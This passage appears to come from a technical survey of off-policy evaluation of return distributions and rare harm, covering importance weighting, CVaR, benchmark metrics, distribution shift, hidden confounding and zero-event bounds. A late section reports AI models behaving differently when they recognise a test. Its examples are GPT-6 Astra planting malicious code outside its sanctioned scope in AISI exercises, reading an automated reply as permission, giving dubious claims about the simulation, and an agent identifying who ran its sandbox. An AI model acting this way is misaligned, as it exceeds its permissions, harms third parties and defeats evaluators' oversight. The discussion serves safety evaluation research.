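Suppose the target policy takes the fast action half the time. To see how the gap between policies affects estimates of the accident probability, a researcher compares a behaviour policy that takes the fast action 10% of the time with one that takes it 40% of the time. The weight of a fast episode falls from 5 to 1.25, but the expected number of accidents in 1,000 episodes also rises from one to four. To separate the two effects, the researcher can shorten the second log to 250 episodes, so that both logs contain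 one accident on average. The reweighted estimate then has the same standard deviation, 0.005, for both logs. In this example, the expected number of accidents limits the estimate's precision, and the gap between policies matters only because it changes that number.

The number of accidents also varies by chance from log to log. A researcher could generate many logs and report results separately for logs with no accidents, one accident, and more than one. Deleting accidents from a log to make the test harder would be a mistake, because the remaining episodes would no longer be a fair sample from the behaviour policy.

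Changing the horizon usually changes the range of returns. A Wasserstein error of 1 is small if returns span 1,000 points and large if they span 2, so researchers should divide errors by the range or standard deviation of the true returns before comparing them across horizons or tasks.

If neither the environment nor the target policy is random, each starting state has only one possible return, so a method that correctly predicts the mean return from each state also gets the whole distribution right. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* added random pushes to Cliffwalk because the original game has no randomness. Hong and colleagues similarly repeated their Atari tests with random rewards.

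A researcher can test how estimators handle hidden state by letting the simulator use a variable, such as ice on the road, and leaving it out of the log. If neither policy's choices depend on that variable, the true return distribution is the same with or without it in the log. Any loss of accuracy therefore comes from the estimator. Whole-episode reweighting should be unaffected, while single-step methods may miss the tail of the distribution.

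### Two shortcuts for making logs

Researchers can turn a classification dataset into a one-step decision problem. The features of each example become the state, the possible labels become the actions, and choosing the correct label gives a reward of 1. The researcher uses the behaviour policy to pick one label per example and records only that label's reward. Because the dataset contains the correct label, the researcher also knows the reward of every other label, and can calculate the target policy's true reward distribution without a simulator.

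Huang and colleagues used this design, which is cheap and exact but has almost no tail to estimate. If the target policy is right with probability $p$, the mean reward is $p$ and

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-p}{\alpha}\right)$$

For a policy that is right 90% of the time, CVaR at 5% is 0. An estimator that estimated the policy's accuracy as 50% would also give 0, a perfect score. At the 50% level, CVaR is 0.8, and its error is twice the error in the mean as long as the estimated accuracy is above 50%. Giving a few particular mistakes a penalty of 100 would turn the same data into a test of rare harm.

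The other shortcut builds the behaviour policy by mixing the target policy with random actions:

$$\beta(a \mid s) = \lambda\, \pi(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of actions and $\lambda$ is the share of decisions that follow the target. This guarantees coverage. The first term alone makes $\beta$ at least $\lambda\pi$, so no single decision can have a weight above $1/\lambda$. The random part lowers the limit further:

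$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} \le \frac{1}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)/K}$$

In Kuang and colleagues' hardest CartPole log, 40% of the actions came from the target policy. CartPole has two actions, so if the rest were uniformly random, the largest possible weight for one decision was $1/(0.4 + 0.3) \approx 1.43$, compared with 5 in the running example. Over 200 steps, however, these weights can multiply to $1.43^{200}$, or about $10^{31}$. Mixing target-policy actions into the log therefore helps single-step methods much more than whole-episode reweighting.

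Random actions can also produce a log with many harmful outcomes. In Cliffwalk, an agent that acts at random half the time chooses to step over the edge with probability 1/8 at each step it takes beside the cliff, which gives an estimator plenty of falls to learn from. The worst outcomes are scarce in data from careful drivers and doctors, because they worked to avoid them. A more realistic test would include behaviour policies that someone designed or trained separately, including some that avoid dangerous actions. The researcher would then have to measure coverage, since the test's design would no longer guarantee it.

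### How the choice of error measure changes the winner

The largest CDF gap measures misplaced probability regardless of how far it is from the right place, while Wasserstein distance also accounts for that distance. CVaR error depends only on the worst outcomes. Because of these differences, the choice of metric can reverse the ranking of estimators.

In the running example, the target policy's return is −93 with probability 0.005, 6 with probability 0.5 and 7 with probability 0.495. Suppose two estimators predict this distribution. Estimator A omits the accidents and predicts 6 and 7 with equal probability. Estimator B predicts the correct probability and return for accidents, but its predictions for ordinary returns are all one point too low.

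| Error | Estimator A | Estimator B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest CDF gap | 0.005 | 0.5 | A |
| Wasserstein distance, $p = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.995 | A |
| Energy distance | 0.005 | 0.99 | A |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.995 | A |
| CVaR at 5% | 9.9 | 0.9 | B |
| Accident probability | 0.005 | 0 | B |

If a benchmark scored only the first four rows, the estimator that cannot detect accidents would rank highest, although estimator B is clearly better for judging safety.

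Hong and colleagues prove a relation that shows how far two of these measures can diverge. For returns that span a range of width $D$, if $E$ is the energy distance, then the Wasserstein distance satisfies

$$\frac{E}{2} \le W_1 \le \sqrt{\frac{D\,E}{2}}$$

Estimator A is exactly at the upper limit, since $\sqrt{100 \times 0.005/2} = 0.5$. Overlooked accidents are therefore a worst case for energy distance, because it gives them the smallest value the relation allows.

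The same thing happens with real estimators in Cliffwalk. The complement of the CDF did better for the worst outcomes and the mean cost, but the direct estimate did better for the best outcomes. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* suggests that analysts might choose an estimator based on the risk measure they need, but leaves how to do this to future work.

Squared error also treats overestimates and underestimates of CVaR alike, but only an overestimate makes a dangerous policy look safe. In the running example, the reweighted CVaR at 5% has almost no bias when averaged over logs of 1,000 episodes, but it is 9.9 points too high whenever a log has no accident. A safety benchmark should report how often an estimate is too favourable by more than a stated margin.

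When a method gives an interval, the evaluator measures its coverage, the share of logs in which the interval contains the true value. Width matters too, because an interval from −93 to 7 would always contain the true CVaR but be too wide to be useful. Estimating coverage takes many logs. For a method with 95% coverage, the standard error of the measured coverage is about one percentage point with 500 logs and five points with 20. With five logs of the running example, there is a 10% chance that every log contains an accident, in which case the evaluator would not see that the bootstrap fails on logs without accidents.

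### Measures for choosing between policies

Analysts often want to choose between several candidate policies, and then an error matters only if it changes the choice. Rank correlation measures how closely the estimated ranking of the candidates matches the true ranking. Regret@$k$ is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the best one among the estimator's top $k$, so it is zero if the top $k$ includes the best candidate.

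"Value" here normally means the mean return, so neither measure detects rare harm. The steady, fast and reckless actions, treated as three candidate policies, have means of 6, 6 and 6.5. An estimator that gives these means exactly would rank the reckless policy first and have a regret@1 of zero. The policies' CVaRs at 5% are 6, −13 and −31.5, so if the benchmark used CVaR as the value, the same choice would have a regret of 37.5.

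Regret@k also ignores what happens while someone tries out the top $k$ policies to find the best. SharpeRatio@k, named after a measure that investors use, takes some account of this:

$$\mathrm{SharpeRatio@}k = \frac{\text{best true value in the top } k \;-\; \text{value of the behaviour policy}}{\text{standard deviation of the true values in the top } k}$$

Suppose the behaviour policy has a value of 5. One estimator's top two policies have true values of 10 and 6, and another's top two have true values of 10 and −30. If 10 is the best value available, both estimators have a regret@2 of zero. Their ratios are $5/2 = 2.5$ and $5/20 = 0.25$, so the second estimator scores lower for putting a terrible policy among the two to be tried.

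However, the standard deviation in this ratio measures variation between policies and leaves out variation between episodes of one policy. If the top two are the steady and reckless actions, their mean values differ by only 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.25 and the ratio is $1.5/0.25 = 6$. This looks excellent even though the reckless action crashes in 2% of trips.

### What the published comparisons score

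A ranking of estimators by their accuracy on the mean doesn't show how they would rank on the tail. Some of the best mean estimators may not have a counterpart for the whole distribution. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* notes that two approaches, one that reweights single states instead of whole episodes and one based on regression, reach theoretical limits on accuracy in estimating the mean. In 2022 it was an open question whether either could be extended to the CDF.

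The same paper checked whether estimating the whole CDF makes the mean less accurate. In Cliffwalk, the mean computed from the estimated CDF was at least as accurate as a direct estimate for the plain reweighting and doubly robust methods. For self-normalised weights, the direct estimate was sometimes better on small logs, but the difference disappeared as the logs grew. The two means should be identical if both versions weight whole episodes, so the difference probably comes from the paper's implementation.

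Papers on distributional methods have mostly designed their own tests. The table compares four of them.

| Paper | Task | Repetitions | Scores | Tail measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Classification datasets | 500 | CDF gap, mean, variance, CVaR | CVaR at 50% |
| *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* | Cliffwalk, diabetes | 1,000 and 100 | CDF gap, mean, CVaR | Worst 25% |
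| Hong and colleagues | Linear control, Atari | 50 and 5 | Wasserstein distance | None |
| Kuang and colleagues | CartPole, one-step problem | 100 for the one-step problem | Wasserstein distance, error in the mean | None |

None of these tests scored estimates of a tail smaller than a quarter of the outcomes. Their results are also hard to combine. Kuang and colleagues and the earlier paper on Bellman residual minimisation both reported Wasserstein errors on CartPole, but they used different target policies and logs, so a smaller error in one paper doesn't mean its method is better.

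The linear control test shows how much the details can matter. The state follows a linear rule with no randomness, and the reward is quadratic plus normal noise. The behaviour policy chooses with equal probability among five actions, one of which is always the action the target policy would choose. Hong and colleagues compared FLE, the method of repeated likelihood fits, with versions of their own method that each minimise a different discrepancy. The table gives the average Wasserstein error over 50 simulations.

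| Logged steps | Squared density difference | Energy distance | Kullback–Leibler | FLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.264 | 0.627 | 0.630 | 1.567 |
| 1,000 | 0.094 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.477 |

FLE appears far worse, with a gap of almost 15 times at 1,000 steps, even though maximising the likelihood aims at the same answer as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Hong and colleagues explain that their versions calculated the updated distribution with an exact formula, while FLE drew random returns from it, which added noise. Most of the gap therefore comes from having that formula. Drawing many returns for each logged step would have made the comparison fairer.

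The differences among the other three columns depend on the amount of data. At 300 steps, the density version leads energy distance by about 4.5 standard errors. At 1,000 steps, the lead is less than one standard error, which is too small to tell which is better. The main Atari comparison used only five seeds, so small differences between methods are even harder to interpret there.

The linear control test measures a distance between distributions, but it does not test how well the methods estimate the tail. Every model the methods could choose was a normal distribution with the correct spread built in, so the models differed only in their means. The Wasserstein distance between two such distributions is the difference between their means.

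## What if test conditions differ from those of use?

In a benchmark, the same simulator usually produces both the log and the true answer. In practice, the log is collected before the new policy runs, and perhaps in another city or on other patients. Off-policy methods correct for the change of policy but assume that everything else stays the same.

### Four things that can change

For a one-step decision, the probability of an episode and its record is a product of four factors:

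$$p(s) \times \pi(a \mid s) \times p(g \mid s, a) \times m(r \mid s, a, g)$$

The first factor is how often situation $s$ occurs, the second is how the policy acts, the third is what return $g$ the environment gives in response, and the fourth is what record $r$ someone makes of the episode. Importance weights replace $\beta$ with $\pi$ in the second factor and leave the other three unchanged.

| What changes | Example | What data can check | What remains an assumption |
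|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Fast action rises from 10% to 50% of trips | Whether the two policies' action probabilities overlap | Nothing unrecorded influenced the logged choices |
| Mix of situations | Icy trips rise from 1% to 5% | Whether new situations resemble logged ones | The record includes every feature that matters |
| Environment's response | Worn tyres make fast driving riskier | Outcomes of actions someone has taken in the new conditions | Outcomes of actions nobody has taken there |
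| Recording | Drivers stop reporting small accidents | A sample of records, against an independent source | The rest of the records have similar errors |

An analyst can correct for a new mix of situations by multiplying each episode's weight by a second weight, $p_{\text{new}}(s)/p_{\text{old}}(s)$. This requires a sample of the new situations, but not their outcomes. In the version of the running example where 1% of trips are icy and every fast trip on ice crashes, if 5% of trips will be icy in use, each icy episode gets an extra weight of 5 and each dry one about 0.96. The target policy's estimated probability of harm rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. But a fast icy trip now has a total weight of 25, and a log of 1,000 episodes contains only one such trip on average.

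This works only if the log records whether there was ice. Otherwise the analyst sees that a fast action used to lead to a crash 1% of the time and now does so 5% of the time, which looks like a change in the environment's response. Whether a shift belongs in the second or third row of the table therefore depends on what the log records.

### Checks on the log and on new data

An analyst checks overlap by listing, for each kind of situation, the smallest probability that the behaviour policy gave to any action the target policy would take. If the analyst has to estimate these probabilities, a smooth model may assign a 2% probability to giving patients with kidney disease a drug that doctors never give them.

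A sharper check than the overall average weight is to compare the mix of starting situations in the weighted and unweighted logs. The two should match, because the expected weight is 1 in every starting situation. Suppose 10% of trips are icy, and drivers take the fast action on 11% of dry trips but only 1% of icy ones. An analyst who uses the overall figure of 10% for every trip gives fast trips a weight of 5 and other trips a weight of 0.556. The average weight is 1, which looks correct. But the weighted share of icy trips is $0.1 \times (0.01 \times 5 + 0.99 \times 0.556) = 6\%$ instead of 10%, which shows that the action probabilities are wrong. Analysts can also delete the most influential episode and recompute the estimate. In the log of 1,000 episodes with one accident, deleting the accident moves CVaR at 5% from −3.9 to 6.

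These checks concern the log's own environment, so detecting a change of environment takes new data and a two-sample test. The analyst measures the distance between the logged sample and the new one, then shuffles the labels "logged" and "new" many times, measuring the distance again each time. If few shuffles give a distance as large as the original, the two samples probably come from different distributions. The distance can be the largest gap between the two samples' CDFs when comparing a single number, or a kernel distance when comparing many features at once, like the one Zenati and colleagues use to compare two policies. A comparison of outcomes should use the same policy in both environments, since a change of policy would also change the outcomes.

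Such tests are weak at detecting changes in rare events, which matter most for safety. With 1,000 episodes in each sample, the largest CDF gap has to exceed about 0.061 to be significant at the 5% level. If the behaviour policy's accident rate rose from 0.1% to 5%, the gap would be 0.049 and the test would usually miss it, although the new sample would contain about 50 accidents and the log about one. Comparing accident counts separately would easily reveal the change. Even a test on a single rare feature would miss a doubling of icy trips from 1% to 2% more than half the time. A confidence interval for the difference is more useful than a passed test because it shows how large a change the data cannot rule out.

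### Widening the band by an assumed amount

Chandak and colleagues extend their confidence band to a new environment by assuming a limit on how far the target policy's CDF can move:

$$\sup_\nu \big|F^{(2)}(\nu) - F^{(1)}(\nu)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

They then lower the band's lower edge by $\varepsilon$, raise its upper edge by $\varepsilon$, and clip both to between 0 and 1. If the original band held with 95% confidence and the assumption is true, the wider band does too. One of their examples is a medical treatment developed for one demographic group and applied to another.

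The factor $D/\alpha$ multiplies this shift as it does estimation error, so in the running example an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 can move CVaR at 5% by up to 20 points. For the log of 100,000 episodes, the limits from the three key points were −8.5 and 0.6. With the wider band they become about −28 and 6.

Most of that width comes from $\varepsilon$, so a larger log would hardly narrow it. $\varepsilon$ is hard to estimate because it concerns a policy that nobody has run in either environment. If fast trips became twice as dangerous, the behaviour policy's accident rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points and the target policy's by 0.5. An analyst who used the shift measured under the behaviour policy as $\varepsilon$ would therefore set it five times too low. A fixed $\varepsilon$ is also a crude description of rare harm. At 0.01, it allows an accident probability of 0.5% to triple and a probability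 of zero to rise to 1%.

### Forecasting a drifting environment

When conditions change gradually, past episodes may show a trend. Chandak and colleagues assume that the CDF at each return follows a smooth curve over time, a weighted sum of fixed functions such as sines and cosines. For each episode $i$ and key point $\kappa$, they compute $W_i\,\mathbf{1}\{G_i \le \kappa\}$, an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the CDF at that moment. They fit the curve to these values by least squares and extend it to a future episode. They get an interval from the wild bootstrap, which refits the curve many times after randomly altering the residuals, for example by flipping their signs. Each residual stays with its own episode, so the method can handle episodes with very different amounts of noise. The intervals are approximate, and their error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the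 number of past episodes.

They tested this on a simulated recommender system with five items, where users' interests changed over time. The log held 1,000 episodes of uniformly random recommendations. The target policy was nearly optimal for episode 1,001, and the task was to bound its return distribution in that episode. When interests stayed constant, both the ordinary band and the forecast band approximately contained the true CDF, and the ordinary band was narrower. As interests changed faster, the ordinary band missed the true CDF, and at the highest speed it missed by a wide margin. The forecast band was more accurate throughout, and it widened as the speed of change increased.

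A recommender produces informative rewards in every episode, but rare accidents provide little data for fitting a trend. In the log of 1,000 episodes with one accident, the series at −93 is 999 zeros and a single 5. A straight line fitted to it forecasts an accident probability of about 2% if the accident came last and −1% if it came first. A smooth curve also can't anticipate an abrupt change such as the first ice of the winter.

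### Taking the worst case over nearby environments

Distributionally robust evaluation replaces the question of what the new environment will be with a set of candidates, and reports the policy's lowest value over the set. The usual set contains every environment $P_1$ within a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\delta$ of the logged environment $P_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, P_0) = \mathbb{E}_{P_1}\!\left[\log \frac{dP_1}{dP_0}\right] \le \delta$$

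Both the mix of situations and the response may differ. The search covers infinitely many environments but reduces to a search over one number:

$$V_\delta = \max_{\eta > 0} \Big\{ -\eta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-G/\eta}\big] - \eta\,\delta \Big\}$$

The worst environment multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{-G/\eta}$, which is largest for the lowest returns. In the running example with $\delta = 0.01$, the best $\eta$ is about 77, and this reweighting raises the target policy's accident probability from 0.5% to 1.8% and lowers its mean return from 6 to 4.7. CVaR at 5% can fall from −3.9 to about −29 over the same set.

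*Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) estimates the expectation in this formula with self-normalised importance weights. Normalising is essential because, with plain weights, the expression grows without limit as $\eta$ increases whenever the average weight is below $e^{-\delta}$. For $\delta = 0.01$, this threshold is about 0.99, and the average weight falls below it in about 40% of logs of 1,000 episodes in the running example.

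That estimator needs the behaviour policy's true action probabilities. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, remove this requirement for one-step problems:

1. Split the log into several parts. Hold out one part at a time and fit all the models on the others.
2. Fit the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and use half of the fitting data to get a rough value of $\eta$.
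3. On the other half, fit two outcome models at that rough value. One predicts $e^{-G/\eta}$ and the other $G\,e^{-G/\eta}$.
4. On the held-out part, correct each model's predictions with importance-weighted errors, as in the doubly robust CDF.
5. Average these corrected estimates over all the parts, solve for the best $\eta$, and insert it into the formula for $V_\delta$.

Since the outcome models depend on $\eta$, a direct approach would refit them for every value tried. Fitting them once, near the right $\eta$, is enough because small errors in the models have almost no effect on the final estimate. If the errors in the outcome models and the action probabilities together shrink fast enough, the estimate's error shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$, with the lowest possible variance in large samples. In simulations, the method outperformed the alternatives Kallus and colleagues tried. Their theory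 assumes that every possible reward has at least some fixed positive probability after every action. This fails for the steady action, which always returns 6.

A KL set also excludes any outcome that the logged environment could not produce. If the log contains no accident, the estimated environment has none, and neither does any environment in the set. In the running example, the estimated mean would then be 6.5 and the "worst case" at $\delta = 0.01$ would be about 6.4. That is higher than the true mean of 6 even without any shift.

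Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023) raise this objection in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* and use Wasserstein distance instead, which requires more computation. A Wasserstein set can include returns absent from the log. In a set of radius $r$ around the return distribution, the mean can fall by at most $r$ and CVaR at 5% by at most $20r$. A radius of 1 would allow 1% of trips to lose 100 points, even if the log contained no accident. For longer episodes, *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds a separate Wasserstein set for each state and computes the lowest and highest values over the set, which serve as an interval.

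Kallus and colleagues treat $\delta$ as fixed in advance, and mention that methods exist for calibrating it from data. It can be based on how much past environments, such as last winter and last summer, differed. *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) takes the worst case over several environments directly, but notes that protecting against unobserved ones requires further assumptions.

An analyst can also start from the limit on harm and find the largest radius $\delta$ at which the policy stays within it. If the limit is 1%, that radius is about 0.0019 for the target policy in the running example. This shift is so small that a pilot of about 500 trips under the target policy could not reliably detect it, because the expected log-likelihood ratio between the two environments would be only 1. The largest tolerable radius seems more useful to a decision-maker than a worst case at a radius chosen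 by convention.

### Causes missing from the log

A hidden confounder influences both the logged action and the outcome but is missing from the log. Taufiq stresses that it can make an action's effect impossible to determine, even with unlimited logged data.

In the earlier example, drivers take the fast action on 11% of dry trips and 1% of icy ones. Suppose nobody recorded the ice, and fast trips crash 0.8% of the time on dry roads and about 21% of the time on ice. The logged fast trips then have an accident rate of 1%, because nearly all of them were on dry roads. A target policy that goes fast on half of all trips, icy or not, causes an accident on 1.4% of all trips, but reweighting with the drivers' overall 10% probability of going fast gives an estimate of 0.5%.

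Recorded action probabilities would solve the problem. If the log contained the probability that applied to each trip, 11% or 1%, the weights would be about 4.5 and 50, and the estimate would be correct on average even if the log didn't record the ice. Chandak and colleagues give the example of automated loan decisions in which the old policy used race or gender and the new one may not.

When nobody recorded the probabilities, sensitivity analysis asks how strong the hidden influence would have to be to change the conclusion. A standard model assumes that knowing the hidden factor would change the odds of the logged action by at most a factor $\Lambda$. If the apparent probability is $\beta$, the true probability $\beta^*$ for that episode satisfies

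$$1 + \frac{1}{\Lambda}\left(\frac{1}{\beta} - 1\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta^*} \;\le\; 1 + \Lambda\left(\frac{1}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

The analyst multiplies these limits by $\pi$ to get a range for each episode's weight, then searches within those ranges for the weights that give the worst result. The average weight for each action in each situation must stay at its original value. In the log of 1,000 episodes, the search raises the weight of the one accident to its maximum, $0.5\,(1 + 9\Lambda)$, and slightly lowers the weights of the other fast trips.

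| $\Lambda$ | Weight of the accident | Highest probability of harm | Lowest CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden influence) | 5 | 0.5% | −3.9 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.95% | −12.8 |
| 5 | 23 | 2.3% | −39.5 |
| 11 | 50 | 5% | −93 |

These figures leave out sampling error. A claim that harm stays below 1% holds up to a $\Lambda$ of about 2.1. Ice changes the drivers' odds by a factor of 11, so the true figure of 1.4% lies within the last row's limit, but CVaR has reached its lowest possible value by that row. Analysts often judge what $\Lambda$ is plausible by omitting a recorded feature, such as the hour of day, and measuring how much the odds change. This comparison is informative only if the hidden factor matters no more than the recorded one.

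For problems with many steps, *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies a similar limit to the environment's transitions. If each next state can become at most $\Lambda$ times more or less likely, the worst case multiplies the probability of the worst fraction $1/(1+\Lambda)$ of next states by $\Lambda$ and divides the rest by $\Lambda$. These changes compound across steps, so in the example of a vehicle that skids on 10% of fast trips and crashes after 10% of skids, a $\Lambda$ of 2 raises both rates to 20% and the accident probability from 1% to 4%. The paper notes that the true worst case can be intractable to compute even with a simulator, so it tests its estimator on a problem in which smaller states are always better and the worst transitions are therefore known exactly.

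Taufiq develops bounds that allow for any amount of hidden confounding over a sequence of decisions. For a single decision, he uses an outcome only when the logged action matches the target policy's choice, and assumes nothing about the rest. In the running example the two choices differ half the time, so the probability of harm could be anywhere between 0.05% and about 50%. That range is too wide to justify approving the policy, but it would show that a simulator predicting harm on 60% of trips was wrong. Taufiq uses his bounds in this way to test digital twins, which are simulators of a particular real system, such as a patient's physiology.

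### Systems that can recognise a test

AI models add a difficulty that drivers and dosing rules seldom pose, because a model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested. Let $z$ stand for those signs. The policy is then $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, and a log of tests contains only the kind of $z$ that tests produce. To reweight the log, an analyst would need

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s, z_{\text{use}})}{\pi(a \mid s, z_{\text{test}})}$$

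and the numerator is the behaviour in use, which is what the test was supposed to find out. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but causes harm in 10% of the others and 10% of the time in use. The measured rate is 2%, and a million more tests would only make that 2% more precise.

A model may recognise a test without leaving any trace, so discarding the runs in which it visibly did so may not remove every affected run. In its system card for the language model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) measures "metagaming", or reasoning about grading, rewards and monitoring, only where the model states it in its chain of thought, the text it generates before answering. The card separates this from "oversight gaming", in which the model also acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. Neither measure would include a model that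 adapted to the test without writing about it.

Hiding the signs of a test is also difficult. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes (isolated test environments) had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite initial countermeasures.

A more direct approach is to vary the signs deliberately. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) studies a security incident at AISI by restarting a model from the summary of its earlier work, with selected information changed. Simulated tools respond to whatever the model does next. Comparing the restarts shows which information affected the model's behaviour, but only for the changes that the researchers thought to try.

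### One rate, many conditions

AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much a measured rate depends on test conditions. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested models on simulated cybersecurity exercises that were very hard to solve by permitted means. They counted how often a model went outside the exercise and tried to plant malicious code in other people's software. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block such activity, were off for Astra.

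The scenarios were written to elicit the behaviour, so 29.2% is not the share of ordinary tasks in which Astra would attack someone. The instructions listed what was in scope but did not explicitly exclude everything else. On ten scenarios that had most often led to violations in early testing, Astra took the most severe action in 26 of 50 runs. With one added sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. The rate fell by a factor of about six, a larger difference than the one between the two models in the main test, which was a factor of under five.

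The test covered instructions with and without such a sentence, so an analyst who knew how often real instructions contain one could correct for the difference by reweighting. If the sentence appeared in half of the tasks, the rate on those ten scenarios would be about 30%. Reweighting could not correct for differences in how the human operator responds, because no run contains a person who refused. In the same scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and always got an automated message to use its best judgement, which it treated as approval in 44%.

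Recognizing the simulation may have raised the measured rate in this case, since Astra sometimes cited signs of simulation as a reason to proceed. Souly and colleagues caution that this may have been a justification rather than the cause. Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and it claimed to find nonexistent errors in the simulation. Test awareness can therefore bias the measured rate up or down, and a model's own account of what it noticed may not reveal which.

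OpenAI reports the opposite result from its own tests in realistic browsing and workplace environments, where Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Both results can be correct, because the tasks, tools and safeguards differed.

A test's actual conditions may also differ from the intended ones. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra and a successor took control of a simulated company network in every completed run of a later AISI test. Their safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network, which makes success more likely than in use. On the other hand, AISI noted that a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems more easily than the designers had planned.

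## How rare an unsafe outcome can the data reveal?

Suppose a policy runs for $n$ independent episodes and nobody is harmed. If the probability of harm per episode is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This gives a 95% upper limit on the probability of harm. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. After 100 operations without a disaster, the upper limit is still about 3%. One harmful event raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, and two to $6.3/n$.

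This limit assumes that the episodes are independent. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each complete 1,000 trips without an accident, for a million trips in total. For a manufacturing fault that would have caused an accident in any affected vehicle, the limit is 0.3% of vehicles, not three in a million trips.

An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the rule becomes more pessimistic when analysts combine probabilities. Suppose engineers test ten components separately, $n$ times each, and see no failures. Adding the ten limits gives $30/n$. But the chance of seeing no failures in any test depends only on the sum of the ten failure rates, so the 95% limit on that sum is $3/n$.

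*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian analysis that includes existing knowledge of the risk, and warns that different "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting advice. With a uniform prior, a clean record gives an average risk of about $1/n$ and a 95% upper limit of $3/n$. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, they are $0.5/n$ and $1.9/n$. Surgeons can base an informative prior on similar operations. For a new kind of system, however, the prior may be little more than a guess, and a clean record does little to correct it.

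### A clean log from another policy

The $3/n$ limit applies to the policy that produced the log. An episode is at most $W_{\max}$ times as likely under the target policy as under the logging policy, where $W_{\max}$ is the largest importance weight. A clean log therefore gives a limit of $3W_{\max}/n$ on the target policy's probability of harm. In the running example, $W_{\max}$ is 5, so a clean log of 1,000 episodes gives a limit of 1.5%, the same limit that 200 clean episodes of the target policy would give. Dividing 3 by the log's effective sample size of 360 would give 0.8%, which is too low because accidents happen only in the heavily weighted fast trips.

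In the earlier example of 100 mildly mismatched steps, the largest weight is about 860 billion. A log with no unsafe outcomes would need roughly 2.6 trillion episodes to bring this limit below 100%.

If the target policy takes an action in 0.1% of episodes and the log never contains that action, this limit cannot fall below 0.1%, however long the log is. The log would look the same whether the action was harmless or always ended in disaster. The same applies to a dangerous state that only the new action can reach. Ruling out such harm requires a trial, a simulator or knowledge of how the system works.

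### Rare per episode, common at scale

If a policy runs ten million episodes a day, a one-in-a-million risk of harm per episode means about ten harmful events a day. When each episode is a trip, a passenger deciding whether to take one needs to know the risk per trip, while an operator or regulator also needs the expected number of harmful events across all trips.

If a policy passes $n$ test episodes without harm and then runs for $m$ episodes, the upper limit on the expected number of harmful events is $3m/n$. Lowering that limit to one event requires $3m$ test episodes without harm. For a policy that runs ten million episodes a day for a year, that is about 11 billion test episodes.

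Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a company that considers one at-fault accident worse than the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To justify deployment, the company would have to show that the accident rate is below one in 100 million miles. By the $3/n$ rule, this would take 300 million miles without an accident.

### Why far quantiles are the hardest to estimate

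When harm varies in severity, an analyst may want to know how bad the worst 1% or 0.1% of outcomes are. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the CDF moves a quantile by about $\varepsilon/f$, where $f$ is the density of returns at that quantile. The density is low in the tails, so a small error in the CDF there causes a large error in the quantile.

Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this for a single distributional Bellman update. With $N$ logged samples of a state and action, the standard error of the $\tau$-quantile is, in large samples, at most

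$$\frac{1}{f(q_\tau)} \sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{N}}$$

The table applies the formula to 1,000 returns from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The last column shows how $1/f$ grows relative to its value at the median.

| Quantile | Standard error | Growth of $1/f$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.67 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 3.0 | 118 |

The paper's finite-sample bound grows like the last column because it leaves out the factor $\tau(1-\tau)$, which shrinks in the tails. The bound therefore exaggerates how much harder the tails are to estimate, although they are still the hardest part in this example. If returns were spread evenly between two limits, the density would not fall in the tails, and the extreme quantiles would be easier to estimate than the median.

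The analysis assumes a smooth CDF with a positive density, so it does not cover the fast action.

### Estimates that are low on purpose

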